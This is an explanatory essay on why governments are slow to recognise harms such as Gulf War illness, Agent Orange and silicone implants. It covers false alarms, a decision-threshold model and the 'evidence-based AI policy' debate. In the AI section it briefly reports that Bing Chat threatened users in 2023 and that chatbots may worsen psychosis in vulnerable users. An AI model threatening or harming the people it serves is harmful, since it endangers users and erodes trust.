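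Other studies only partly agree with these findings. Steele, Furlong and colleagues (2024), in *PON1 Status in Relation to Gulf War Illness*, examined 295 ill veterans and 103 healthy ones. They too found that alarms were associated with illness among RR veterans (odds ratio 8.60) but not among the other types. However, the three types were almost equally common in the sick and the healthy, and the association among RR veterans appeared only in those who had also taken the pills. Pesticides on the skin were associated with illness only in QQ and QR veterans. All these figures are uncertain because the healthy group contained only 13 RR veterans. Vahey, Gifford and colleagues (2021), in *Gene–Toxicant Interactions in Gulf War Illness*, found an interaction between PON1 and the pills among 810 veterans, whereas Haley and colleagues looked for one and found none.

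Hearing an alarm is also a questionable sign that a soldier received a low dose if the detectors could barely register low doses. The usual answer is that a crude measure tends to hide a real interaction rather than create a false one. That is true if the errors are unrelated to a veteran's genes, which they probably are. But an alarm may also indicate something else that happened in the same places, and PON1 acts on more than sarin, so the interaction might not be due to sarin.

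The result also depends on the case definition. In *The effect of disease misclassification on the ability to detect a gene-environment interaction* (2023), Haley, Dever and colleagues compared the CDC and Kansas definitions with a much narrower one that Haley had developed in the 1990s. The CDC definition covered 41.7% of deployed veterans and a version of the Kansas definition 39.0%, while Haley's covered 13.6%, most of them severely affected. The excess was 7.69 under Haley's definition, 2.92 under the CDC's and 3.84 under the Kansas one. Haley and colleagues argue that the broad definitions include people who are ill for other reasons. They may be right, but they judged which definition was best by the strength of the gene–alarm result, which assumes that sarin is the cause. If pills or pesticides made many of the other veterans ill, the narrow definition would include the sarin cases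 and wrongly exclude the rest.

Together, the studies make it likely that nerve agent contributed to some veterans' illness. They do not show how many, and they do not rule out the pills and pesticides that the Advisory Committee had blamed. The evidence was hard to read, but researchers also took a long time to look at it this way. Haley's team collected its survey answers between 2007 and 2010, from veterans who could have answered the same questions fifteen years earlier.

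### The illness in 2026

The diagnostic code that took effect on 1 October 2025 gives doctors a standard way to record Gulf War illness, using criteria adapted from the Kansas definition. Researchers will be able to use it to find patients, many of whom have gone uncounted until now, and see what other diseases they develop. In a survey of 14,103 Gulf veterans that U.S. Medicine reported in *Symptoms Linked to Specific Times, Locations, Exposures*, 31% met the CDC's criteria for severe illness, but only 20% had received the diagnosis from a health professional.

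The code arrives when the veterans are old enough to have many other illnesses. In Haley's national survey, the exclusions in the Kansas definition cut the share of veterans who qualified from 39.0% to 25.6% and removed a disproportionate number of the sickest. A separate team, Jun He and colleagues, had earlier found that the exclusions also weakened genetic results, and they recommend the CDC's severe definition for genetic research. A doctor who applies the exclusions strictly to a 60-year-old with diabetes could miss an illness that began when he was 25.

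There may eventually be a test for the illness. Beatrice Golomb, a doctor at the University of California, San Diego, who also sat on the Advisory Committee, has long suspected that it involves the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Her team has found that they work poorly in veterans with the illness, and Haley's group has reported something similar. Golomb now thinks that impaired energy supply explains the symptoms better than inflammation, which other researchers preferred as an explanation. In a small trial in 2014, she found that the supplement coenzyme Q10 helped, but researchers at the Department of Veterans Affairs tried a slightly different version and saw no benefit. Golomb is recruiting for a larger trial. Evidence of faulty mitochondria would show that something physical is wrong with these veterans, but it would not show which exposure caused it.

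Congress halved the military research fund that covers Gulf War illness and other toxic exposures, from $30 million to $15 million, in the 2025 budget. It kept the fund at that level in 2026 while restoring money to other programmes. Kimberly Sullivan of Boston University told The War Horse that her team could not get funding for a project on biomarkers, the measurable signs in the body that a test would need to detect. Lack of funding will be part of the reason if the evidence is still hard to read in ten years.

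### Claims that failed under a presumption

Since 1994, sick Gulf veterans have not had to prove what caused their illness, because the law presumes that their service did, as it does for diseases linked to Agent Orange. The Department of Veterans Affairs still rejects 80% of their claims, according to The War Horse, and veterans' advocates have taken that figure to Congress. The Government Accountability Office found a similar rate in 2017, when it reported that the department had approved about 17% of Gulf War illness claims in 2015, roughly a third of its approval rate for other disabilities.

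Some of those claims were probably weak, since the symptoms are so common. But a presumption settles only the cause of an illness. Veterans must still convince an examiner that they have a qualifying chronic illness, and the auditors found that most examiners had not taken the department's course on it. Vague symptoms and normal test results, which made the illness difficult for scientists, then count against each veteran's claim. The department could have allowed for this by training its examiners and giving doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt, even without knowing whether sarin or pesticide was to blame.

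Menard, the medic who drooled after taking the pills, had muscle pain, headaches and stomach trouble for nearly thirty years and considered them normal. In about 2020, an examiner diagnosed her with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain. Congress had added fibromyalgia to the presumption in 2001, and the department accepted her claim. If the examiner had attributed the same pain to arthritis, Menard would have had to prove that the war caused it.

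## The case for waiting until a harm is proven

Shell shock, Agent Orange and Gulf War illness all involved real injuries, so in hindsight every year of delay looks like a mistake. Officials who receive a new warning do not have that hindsight. Some warnings are wrong, and acting on those can also hurt people.

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, reports that the epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated before the CDC suspended the programme, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The rate was one in 100,000 to 200,000 among the vaccinated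 and less than one in a million among everyone else, a difference of roughly 160 to 400 extra cases in 40 million people.

One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but his committee never properly discussed the idea. People who favour waiting can cite cases like this, and a much more expensive one that began with a consumer product.

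### The alarm over silicone implants

Companies began selling silicone breast implants in the early 1960s, when the United States had no law on the safety of medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained authority over the implants in 1976 but did not ask the makers for evidence of safety until 1988. By then about a million women had implants. Angell (1996) makes the best-known case that what followed was a disaster in *Science on Trial*. She was a doctor and an editor of the journal that published the two main studies of the implants' safety.

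In the 1980s, doctors published reports of individual women who had developed cancer or connective-tissue diseases, such as lupus, scleroderma and rheumatoid arthritis, after getting breast implants. Juries began to award damages, and in 1990 a television programme presented the implants as dangerous. In November 1991, the FDA's outside experts found the makers' data insufficient but recommended keeping the implants on sale while the companies collected more.

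The FDA's commissioner overruled them within weeks. In *Statement on Silicone Gel Breast Implants*, Kessler (1992) asked doctors to stop using the devices and listed what was still unknown after thirty years of use, including how often implants leaked or broke, whether they raised the risk of cancer, and how they were related to immune diseases. In April he restricted the implants to clinical trials, mainly for women who had lost a breast to cancer. His reason was that the makers had not shown the implants to be safe, though he was careful to say that nobody had found them dangerous.

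Many women believed the FDA would take such a drastic step only if it knew of a danger. Some had their implants removed, and others sued. Dow Corning, one of the main makers, faced some 20,000 lawsuits within two years. In 1994 the companies agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement, including $1 billion for lawyers. Nearly half of all women with implants registered, and half of those said the implants had already made them ill. The fund could not cover so many claims. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy protection, and the settlement collapsed.

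About a quarter of the women with implants had reported an illness from them. Money explains some of these claims. Fear may explain others, since a person who expects to fall ill can develop real fatigue and pain, which doctors call the nocebo effect. Nobody measured how much each contributed.

The alarm also led to dangerous treatment. Lawyers referred large numbers of women to a small group of doctors, one of whom treated more than 4,700 and concluded that silicone had harmed 93% of them. Some of these doctors prescribed a cancer drug or blood-filtering procedures, which cost up to $40,000 and could have serious side effects. If silicone had not made a woman ill, she took those risks for nothing, and her doctor had stopped looking for the real cause.

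Angell feared that the damage would spread to other products containing silicone, such as pacemakers, artificial heart valves and the shunts that drain fluid from the brain. The companies that supplied the raw material earned little from medical devices, so they could easily stop selling to device makers rather than risk being sued.

### What the studies found

When Kessler acted, there was no good evidence for or against a link between silicone implants and disease. About 1% of American women had implants, and about 1% had a connective-tissue disease. Among 100 million women, about 10,000 would have had both by coincidence, so lawyers could have found thousands of sick clients even if silicone were harmless.

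The first careful comparison, a Mayo Clinic study published in June 1994, found a relative risk of 1, meaning no difference, but its margin of error ran from 0.3 to 3, so it could not rule out a threefold increase. The next year, the larger Nurses' Health Study found a relative risk of 0.6. A third study found a relative risk of 1.24, but it relied on women's unverified answers, collected after the publicity had given those with implants more reason to report a disease.

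Congress then asked for a full review. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) examined 17 studies of connective-tissue disease and found them remarkably consistent in showing no raised risk. Its panel also rejected a proposed new "silicone" illness. The definition required a patient to have implants, so nobody could compare how common the illness was in women with and without them. According to California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS*, the panel expressed sympathy and accepted that some of the women were very ill, but found no evidence that their implants had caused it.

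The panel did find that implants often injured the breast itself. Ruptures, infections, painful hardening and repeat operations were common enough to be the main safety problem. Women could weigh those risks if their surgeons explained them. In 2006 the FDA let silicone implants back on the general market.

### A cancer that the studies missed

In 2011 the FDA identified a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, anaplastic large cell lymphoma. The FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* lists 1,380 cases and 64 deaths worldwide reported to the agency by 30 June 2024. Half of the patients whose reports gave a date fell ill more than about eight years after their last implant. Such reports are incomplete and cannot be used to calculate the rate of the disease. Citeline's *Cases Of Rare Lymphoma Linked To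 Breast Implants Increase* gives 2018 estimates of the lifetime risk for women with textured (rough-surfaced) implants, ranging from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,817.

At those rates, a study that followed 10,000 women with textured implants for life would find between 0.3 and 2.6 cases on average. The 1999 panel was therefore unlikely to notice the lymphoma. It wrote that evidence was "lacking" for a link with any specific cancer. This was accurate, but as easy to misread as the Institute's later phrase "insufficient evidence" on low doses of sarin.

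People on both sides can use this history. Kessler said in 1992 that nobody knew whether implants could cause cancer, and he was right. But his restriction protected poorly against this cancer because it exempted implants filled with salt water, which account for 352 of the reported cases. The surface seems to matter much more than the filling. At least 1,010 of the patients had textured implants, and only one is known to have had a smooth implant and no sign of an earlier textured one. The 1999 panel had counted texturing as an improvement because it seemed to reduce hardening, though the panel also complained that makers changed their designs with little or no testing.

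The question of immune disease is also not fully settled. NCHR, an American health advocacy group, reports that an MD Anderson Cancer Center study of almost 100,000 patients found more autoimmune and rare diseases among women with silicone implants. By then, women and their doctors had been hearing about such diseases for decades, and Angell had predicted that this would bias every later study. The earlier studies still make a large effect unlikely.

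The strongest criticism of Kessler is that he acted before anyone had done the research. But the makers had sold implants for thirty years without doing that research, and the FDA had waited twelve years before using its power to require it. Waiting for proof makes sense only if somebody is collecting it, and Angell herself writes that the companies began to fund serious studies only after the ban and should have done so years earlier. If they had started in 1976, the results could have been ready before most of the lawsuits.

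### How many alarms are false?

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two collections of case studies about warnings. The first, published in 2001, had 14 case studies (edie, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*). *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added 20 more (UN-SPIDER, *Early Warning*). The agency concluded that governments should respond to warnings faster, and that officials often mistake a lack of research for evidence of safety.

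All the cases in the 2001 volume were warnings that people had ignored and that proved right. A collection like that cannot show how often warnings prove right, and neither can the histories of shell shock and Agent Orange. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms but received none they considered suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner therefore gathered 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and checked each against scientific reviews. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

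| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Agent Orange, acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Breast implants, mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine, Bendectin |
| Real risk of another kind | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

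Only four of the 88 cases on the list are accepted false alarms. Still, Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced is stronger than the figures support. In 32 cases, the scientific question was still open. Only 32 others ended with a clear verdict of real or false, and four of those, or one in eight, were false. If all the open cases also proved false, the total would be 36 of the 88, or 41%.

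The rule about regulation also excludes some harmful mistakes. After a 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, many British parents refused it for their children. Large studies found no link, but the case did not count because no government had restricted the vaccine. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, did not count either, because lawsuits rather than regulation led its maker to stop selling it in 1983.

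Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study had called many uncertain risks "real". For example, Cox argued, it had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published their criteria so that others could repeat the work.

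The source of the 88 cases limits the study even more. Most came from a few works by critics of health scares, including two books on false alarms. Hansen and Tickner therefore showed that those critics were often wrong, since at least 28 of the supposed false alarms involved real risks. Measuring how often governments act on false alarms would require a list of all the precautions they have taken, and nobody has made one.

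### A threshold for acting

Even knowing how often alarms are false would not settle when to act, because some mistakes are worse than others. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected harm is real, *M* the extra loss from ignoring a real harm instead of acting on it, and *F* the loss from acting on a suspected harm that is not real.

Someone who waits loses *M* if the harm is real, so the expected loss is *pM*. Someone who acts loses *F* if the harm is not real, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is better when

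*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, and therefore

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives the formula above.

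Suppose a product may cause $600 million of harm over the next ten years. A printed warning would cost $6 million and, if the harm is real, prevent $200 million of it. Then *F* is 6 and *M* is 194, the harm prevented minus the cost of the warning. The threshold is 6/200, or 3%. Withdrawing the product would prevent all of the harm but cost its users $400 million in lost benefits. Then *F* is 400, *M* is 200, and the threshold is 67%. If there is a 20% chance that the harm is real, the company should print the warning and keep selling.

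The company should probably also pay for research. With *p* at 20%, keeping the product on sale without further study has an expected loss of $40 million, compared with $320 million for withdrawing it. Suppose a $10 million study could settle the question in a year. If the harm is real, the company would withdraw the product a year late, which adds a loss of a tenth of *M*, or $20 million. The expected loss of studying first is 10 + 0.2 × 20, or $14 million. Pauker and Kassirer derived a similar rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below one threshold, treat if it is above a higher one, and test first if it is in between.

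The formula can justify decisions that turn out badly. Ford's vaccination programme was expected to cost $135 million, and the flu epidemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth the money as long as the chance of an epidemic was above 135/3,900, or about 3.5%. Lawsuits over side effects roughly doubled the bill, which would raise the threshold to about 7%. A reasonable official could have thought an epidemic more likely than that.

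The economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that for many environmental risks, *M* is so much larger than *F* that a government should need only a reasonable doubt about safety to act. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* accepts his logic where a product is easy to give up, such as a food colouring, but adds that it fails if the precaution uses up money needed elsewhere or creates a new danger. Nitrites in cured meat, for example, can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, which is often fatal. In 1978 American regulators decided against a ban. Instead, they lowered the permitted amount of nitrite in bacon and required another additive that blocks the harmful reaction.

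### Why the two sides set different thresholds

Kessler and Angell agreed that in 1992 nobody had good evidence either way, so they had little reason to disagree about *p*. They differed over *F* and *M*. Kessler was leaving implants filled with salt water on sale, which makes *F* look small. Angell counted the lawsuits, the bankruptcy and the threat to heart valves, which make it look large. She also thought *M* was modest for an individual, because even a doubled risk would raise a woman's chance of connective-tissue disease only from 1% to 2%. Across a million women, however, that would be 10,000 more cases.

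Suppose both put *p* at 10%. If Kessler thinks *M* is twenty times *F*, his threshold is about 5%, so he acts. If Angell thinks *F* is twice *M*, her threshold is 67%, so she waits. A new study of *p* will lead them to the same decision only if it moves *p* below 5% or above 67%.

The choice also depends on who would bear the losses. In the invented example, society should withdraw the product if *p* is above 67%. A company that would bear all of *F* but only a tenth of *M* would compare 400 with 20 and wait until *p* passed 95%, which illustrates the self-protection view. A presumption of service connection has the opposite effect, since it lets a government pay veterans at a much lower *p*.

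### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

The same disagreement runs through the debate about regulating AI. Some politicians, researchers and investors argue for "evidence-based AI policy", by which they mean that governments should not impose heavy rules until there is good evidence of the harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote several of them before answering them:

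- California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.
- Martin Casado, a technology investor, wants regulators to learn first how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems.
- The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate it.
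- Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors say that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

These positions are reasonable if *F* is large. A ban on a useful system could cause large losses, and a government that cannot estimate *p* may not know whether it has crossed the threshold.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to publish about their own systems. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that the Bommasani article did not disclose that five of its seventeen signatories had ties to for-profit companies.

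Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They print his words beside a 2024 letter against the California bill and a 1990 article against action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

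The comparison with tobacco shows that a call for more research can be a delaying tactic, but not that it is one with AI. Defenders of breast implants also said that the evidence did not justify action, and studies largely supported them on connective-tissue disease. The evidence on tobacco also differed from the evidence on AI. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, while the AI bill that Newsom vetoed dealt mostly with disasters that had not happened.

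Casper and colleagues have a better argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with a system from rules about how developers do their work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient limits what companies may do, while requiring a nutrition label governs how they do it. Uncertainty about whether an ingredient is harmful can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require a label. They propose 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering powerful models with the government, assessing their risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents. Without such rules, they argue, companies have an incentive not to look for dangers, and they cite legal advice that warns businesses against putting dangers in writing.

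Measures like these have a low *F*, so they can be worthwhile even when *p* is small or very uncertain. Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden, since they call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. They answer two objections by saying that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the information later leads to stricter rules, it will be because people found it persuasive. The implant affair suggests another danger, that the public may take a demand for evidence as proof of harm. But when Kessler gave the makers 90 days to produce their data, a million women already had implants. A request made before a product reaches the market would alarm far fewer people.

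The two camps sound further apart than they are. Bommasani and his co-authors also favour a registry and incident reporting, though they do not say what regulators should do about either. Much of the remaining disagreement is about *F*, this time how much it would cost to make such record-keeping compulsory.

Some commentators already regard the concern about chatbots and psychosis as a false alarm. The American Spectator's *A New Psychosis Consuming America* compares it to earlier fears about the printing press, the telephone, television and video games. The list includes only warnings that the writer thinks were wrong, which is the opposite fault to that of the European agency's first volume. The column concedes that chatbots can magnify an existing illness, and calls them "accelerants, not instigators". If that is true, chatbots harm some people who are already ill, and a company could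 justify a cheap safeguard for vulnerable users before anyone knows whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic.

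## Which explanation accounts for most of the delay

All three wars contain evidence for each of the four views, so studying any one war can't show which cause of delay matters most. A better test is to find cases where one suspected cause was missing and see whether recognition came sooner. The three wars already differ in some ways that are useful for this test.

| | Shell shock | Agent Orange | Gulf War illness |
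|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Minutes to months, sometimes years | Usually years or decades | From during the war to a few years after it |
| Who held the exposure record | Regimental doctors, who rarely kept one in battle | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, which kept no reliable record of pills or pesticides |
| Who would have paid | The British government | The American government, and the manufacturers if they lost in court | The American government |
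| How officials and doctors described sufferers | Nervous, hysterical or short of morale | Mistaken about the cause | Suffering from stress |
| What ended the delay | Nothing entirely; pardons came in 2006 | A 1991 law, after veterans had organized and sued | A 1994 law, then a public admission in 1996 |

Payment came within a few years where latency was short but took decades for most Vietnam veterans, which fits the view that the evidence was hard to interpret. But latency does not explain the other steps of recognition. Shell shock had the shortest latency of the three, yet its sufferers never gained the same standing as wounded men.

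### Thirty exposures

Three cases are too few to conclude much more. In a 2024 study, DAV and MOAA compiled dates for 30 hazards that American forces have been exposed to since 1917. On average, the government took 31.4 years from the first exposure to acknowledge that a hazard existed. Sixteen of the 30 hazards eventually led to a presumption of service connection, and the study's average wait of 34.1 years covers only those 16.

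Only two of the 30 hazards had a wait within five years of the average. Officials acknowledged ten of the hazards within seven years and took 45 years or more to acknowledge another twelve.

The study also reports that a presumption followed acknowledgement by 2.4 years on average. That average is weak evidence that the government pays soon after it admits an exposure, because in ten of the sixteen cases the study took both dates from the same law or regulation, which made the gap zero. In the other six, the presumption came 6.3 years after acknowledgement on average. For Agent Orange, acknowledgement took 16 years and the presumption another 13. For Gulf War illness, each stage took four years.

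DAV and MOAA are campaigning for a law to shorten the wait, and the dates they choose affect how long it appears. They date the acknowledgement of the Gulf's burning oil wells to 2021, although soldiers had lived within sight of the fires and a government committee had discussed the smoke in 2008. They count eight years for Gulf War illness because they use a 1998 law, even though the 1994 law already allowed payment. They also count from the first exposure, so if a cancer takes 20 years to appear, their total includes 20 years for which nobody is to blame.

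Other choices make the delay look shorter than it was. The average of 34.1 years leaves out the fourteen hazards that have no presumption. By 2024, an average of almost 50 years had passed since those exposures began. But some of the fourteen may have harmed nobody, in which case the government had no harm to recognize.

### What the quick cases had in common

The United States created its first presumptions in 1921, four years after it entered the First World War. If a veteran developed tuberculosis or "neuropsychiatric disease" within two years of leaving the forces, the government presumed that his service had caused it. A similar rule covered diseases such as anaemia, diabetes and leukaemia if they developed within one year. In 1945, four years after the country entered the Second World War, it added malaria and other tropical diseases.

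DAV and MOAA attribute this speed to a willingness to give veterans the benefit of the doubt. Nobody had to name an exposure or produce a study. It also helped that the diseases appeared soon after service, and the time limits presumably kept the cost down. From the 1980s, most new claims concerned radiation and toxic chemicals, whose diseases can take decades to appear, and officials began asking for scientific evidence.

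The American rule of 1921 covered mental illness a year before Britain's War Office committee recommended abolishing the name "shell shock". Officials could therefore pay a veteran even if they doubted that war alone had caused his breakdown. But the rule had a two-year deadline, which Robert Dent, the Northumberland miner who collapsed in 1924, would probably have missed.

The quickest acknowledgement came in 2012, when the Pentagon opened a registry for Americans who had been in Japan during the Fukushima nuclear accident the year before. The accident was already public knowledge, a Japanese company owned the reactors, and a registry does not commit anyone to pay. The US government has not since adopted a presumption that the accident caused any illnesses among the people listed.

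In most of the ten quick cases, as at Fukushima, the American forces had not clearly caused the hazard. Three of the rules named no particular hazard, and tropical diseases occur naturally. Other cases involved Iraqi chemical weapons, a fire at an Iraqi sulphur plant and chromium at an Iraqi industrial site. Only the pesticides and depleted uranium of the Gulf War were plainly the forces' own. By contrast, all twelve of the slowest cases involved the forces' own bases, equipment, medical treatments, experiments or accidents.

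This pattern supports the view that institutions protect themselves, but the slow cases are also older. All twelve began before 1978, while seven of the ten quick ones began in 1990 or later, so officials may have become more open over time. The list would show some improvement even if officials had not changed, because it contains only hazards that the government has already acknowledged. An exposure that began in 2003 could appear on a list made in 2024 only if the government acknowledged it within 21 years.

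Acknowledgement has also become easier to get than compensation. Of the seven recent hazards that officials acknowledged quickly, only Gulf War illness has led to a presumption, though that rule may help some veterans who were exposed to the other six.

### Removing one cause at a time

The American military's chemical weapons tests during the Second World War suggest that poor evidence was not the main reason for delay. The military tested mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent, on more than 60,000 of its own members, at least 4,000 of whom faced high concentrations in gas chambers or on contaminated ground. Because the exposures were deliberate, the experimenters would have known who was exposed and roughly how much each man received. But the tests were secret, and the government took 51 years to acknowledge the harm. In 1992 it created a presumption that the tests had caused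 certain illnesses in exposed veterans, a year before the Institute of Medicine finished reviewing the science.

A more recent case is Karshi-Khanabad, a former Soviet air base in Uzbekistan where more than 15,000 Americans served between 2001 and 2005. In 2002 a Pentagon assessment found that between half and three-quarters of the people there would be exposed to elevated levels of petroleum compounds. Mark Jackson, a soldier who served there in 2003, kept a daily journal of his coughs, rashes and headaches. An army study in 2015 reported much higher rates of some cancers among those who had served at the base. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not announce until August 2024 that it would recognize jet fuel, asbestos and other hazards there. The Americans who served at the base had far better records than most Vietnam veterans, but they still waited two decades.

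Almost nobody blamed the victims at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina whose drinking water contained industrial solvents and benzene from the 1950s to the 1980s. Nobody could attribute a child's leukaemia to weak nerves or a wish to escape combat. Yet the government took 59 years to acknowledge the exposure and another five to create a presumption for those who had served there.

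The clearest test of cost as an explanation is the case of sailors who served off the coast of Vietnam. The department at first presumed that Agent Orange had reached them too, then excluded them in 1997 on its lawyers' advice. Members of both parties wanted to restore the sailors' benefits, but the Congressional Budget Office put the cost in the billions, and Congress's rules required it to cut existing benefits to pay for new ones. In January 2019 a federal court ruled that the 1991 law covered anyone who had served within 12 nautical miles of Vietnam. After the ruling, most of the cost counted as existing spending, and Congress passed its own law that year.

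The court interpreted the wording of a statute and produced no new evidence about dioxin. Congress acted once the accounting changed, which suggests that cost controlled the timing. That does not mean the sailors' claims were sound. The scientific doubt about how much herbicide reached ships was reasonable, although DAV and MOAA point out that the 1991 law never required a minimum dose.

### Judges with nothing to pay

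If the fear of paying for a harm distorts judgment, people who would not have to pay should be more willing to recognize the harm. Australia provided a test of this in 1983. Its Vietnam veterans distrusted the official studies and demanded a Royal Commission, an inquiry independent of the government. They got one, led by a federal judge, Phillip Evatt.

The commission rejected almost everything they had claimed. *The Agent Orange Phenomenon* (Coombs, 1988) sets out its reasons. Coombs was the commission's senior counsel, and his chapter appeared in a book co-edited by Alvin Young, the Air Force scientist who had misidentified the drums of herbicide. The commission found that American planes had directly sprayed perhaps 18 to 30 Australians and that none had developed chloracne, as people exposed to high doses of dioxin usually do. It relied on a study of more than 8,500 babies with birth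 defects, whose fathers were no more likely to be Vietnam veterans than the fathers of healthy babies. It accepted that many veterans were ill but blamed the stress of the war.

One body of contrary evidence came from the Swedish researcher Lennart Hardell, who had found more soft tissue sarcoma and lymphoma among people who had worked with such herbicides. Lawyers for the commission and for Monsanto, which took part throughout the inquiry, each questioned him for hours. The commission concluded that publicity had caused recall bias among the patients, and that Hardell's interviewers knew what he was looking for. Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist famous for his work on smoking and lung cancer, wrote to Evatt that nobody should cite Hardell's work any longer.

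Hardell later said, in a *Guardian* article reprinted by the campaign group GMWatch (2006), that the commission had copied its review of the scientific evidence word for word from Monsanto's submission. He also said that Doll was negotiating a new contract with the company at the time. If Hardell is right about the copying, that part of the report was Monsanto's opinion published under a judge's name. The criticisms could still be correct, and recall bias was a fair worry. The accusation of copying does not affect the study of birth defects.

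The commission was also more confident than its evidence allowed. Some critics objected that cancers from the war might not have appeared yet. Coombs replies that the veterans had alleged that cancers had already increased. That answers the veterans' claim but gives little evidence about the next 20 years. He adds that Evatt deliberately avoided a cautious verdict of "not proven". Six years later, the American Congress presumed that Agent Orange caused soft tissue sarcoma and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

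"Cleared" describes only half of what the commission decided. Australian law had long required the government to disprove a veteran's pension claim beyond reasonable doubt. ADSO, a veterans' group, says that by this standard the commission attributed two categories of cancer to Agent Orange. Honest History's *Toxic warfare* reports the same finding and says the commission also found that the veterans' department had denied claimants the benefit of the doubt. If these accounts are right, the same judge reached opposite conclusions about cancer from the same studies because he applied two different legal tests.

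Other judges, who would not have had to pay compensation, also found the case against the herbicide weak in the 1980s. Coombs cites a court in Nova Scotia that refused to stop forestry spraying because it saw little evidence that the chemicals caused cancer in people. Judge Jack Weinstein reached a similar view of the American veterans' evidence. Their agreement is a good reason to think honest uncertainty explains much of the delay over Agent Orange until about 1985.

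Britain's Ministry of Defence paid pensions to many Gulf veterans who fell ill but refused to accept "Gulf War syndrome" as a name for their condition. In 2004 Lord Lloyd, a retired judge, held an inquiry independent of the government, and the ministry declined to take part in its hearings. He concluded that service in the Gulf had made the veterans ill. The next year a pensions tribunal accepted the name as an umbrella term. By then several controlled studies had found more illness among those who went to the Gulf, whereas Evatt had no comparable evidence of cancer in veterans. Independence seems to help once there is good evidence of harm, but it cannot produce that evidence.

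Blame can also persist among people who would save no money by denying pensions. Bird describes a 1994 essay for the Australian War Memorial that was openly hostile to the veterans who had campaigned over Agent Orange. In 2008, some of those veterans began a long effort to have their history rewritten.

### How denial can spread

Officials who reject a warning may sincerely believe it is wrong without having weighed the evidence fairly. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) offers a mathematical model of this, in which sensible people convince themselves that bad news is false because their colleagues have done so.

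The members of a group work on a shared project and all receive the same news about it. When the news is bad, each member can accept it or deny it. Denial is pleasant because people enjoy looking forward to success, but a member who denies the news keeps working on a project he should abandon. If the project still does some good, his continued work benefits his colleagues and makes the truth easier for them to face. If it does harm, his work worsens their prospects, which makes the truth more painful and denial more attractive to them.

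Let *q* be the probability of good news, and let θ_H and θ_L be the value of the project after good and bad news. Let 1 − α be the share of each member's result that depends on the others. Suppose θ_L is negative, so that carrying on after bad news does harm. Then a group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if

(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

and its members care about hope neither too little nor too much. The right-hand side is the damage that a member suffers when everyone else carries on.

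For example, suppose a project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, good news comes four times in five, and 80% of each member's result depends on the others. The left side is 4 and the right side is 8, so the condition holds. Suppose also that working lowers each member's payoff by 1, and that each member gives hope a quarter of the weight he gives to results. Carrying on after bad news then lowers a member's payoff by 3.5. If his colleagues accept the news, denying it brings him comfort worth only 3, so he accepts it too. If they all deny it, the comfort is worth 4, because the truth now includes the damage they are about to do. He then denies it as well, although he has the same information.

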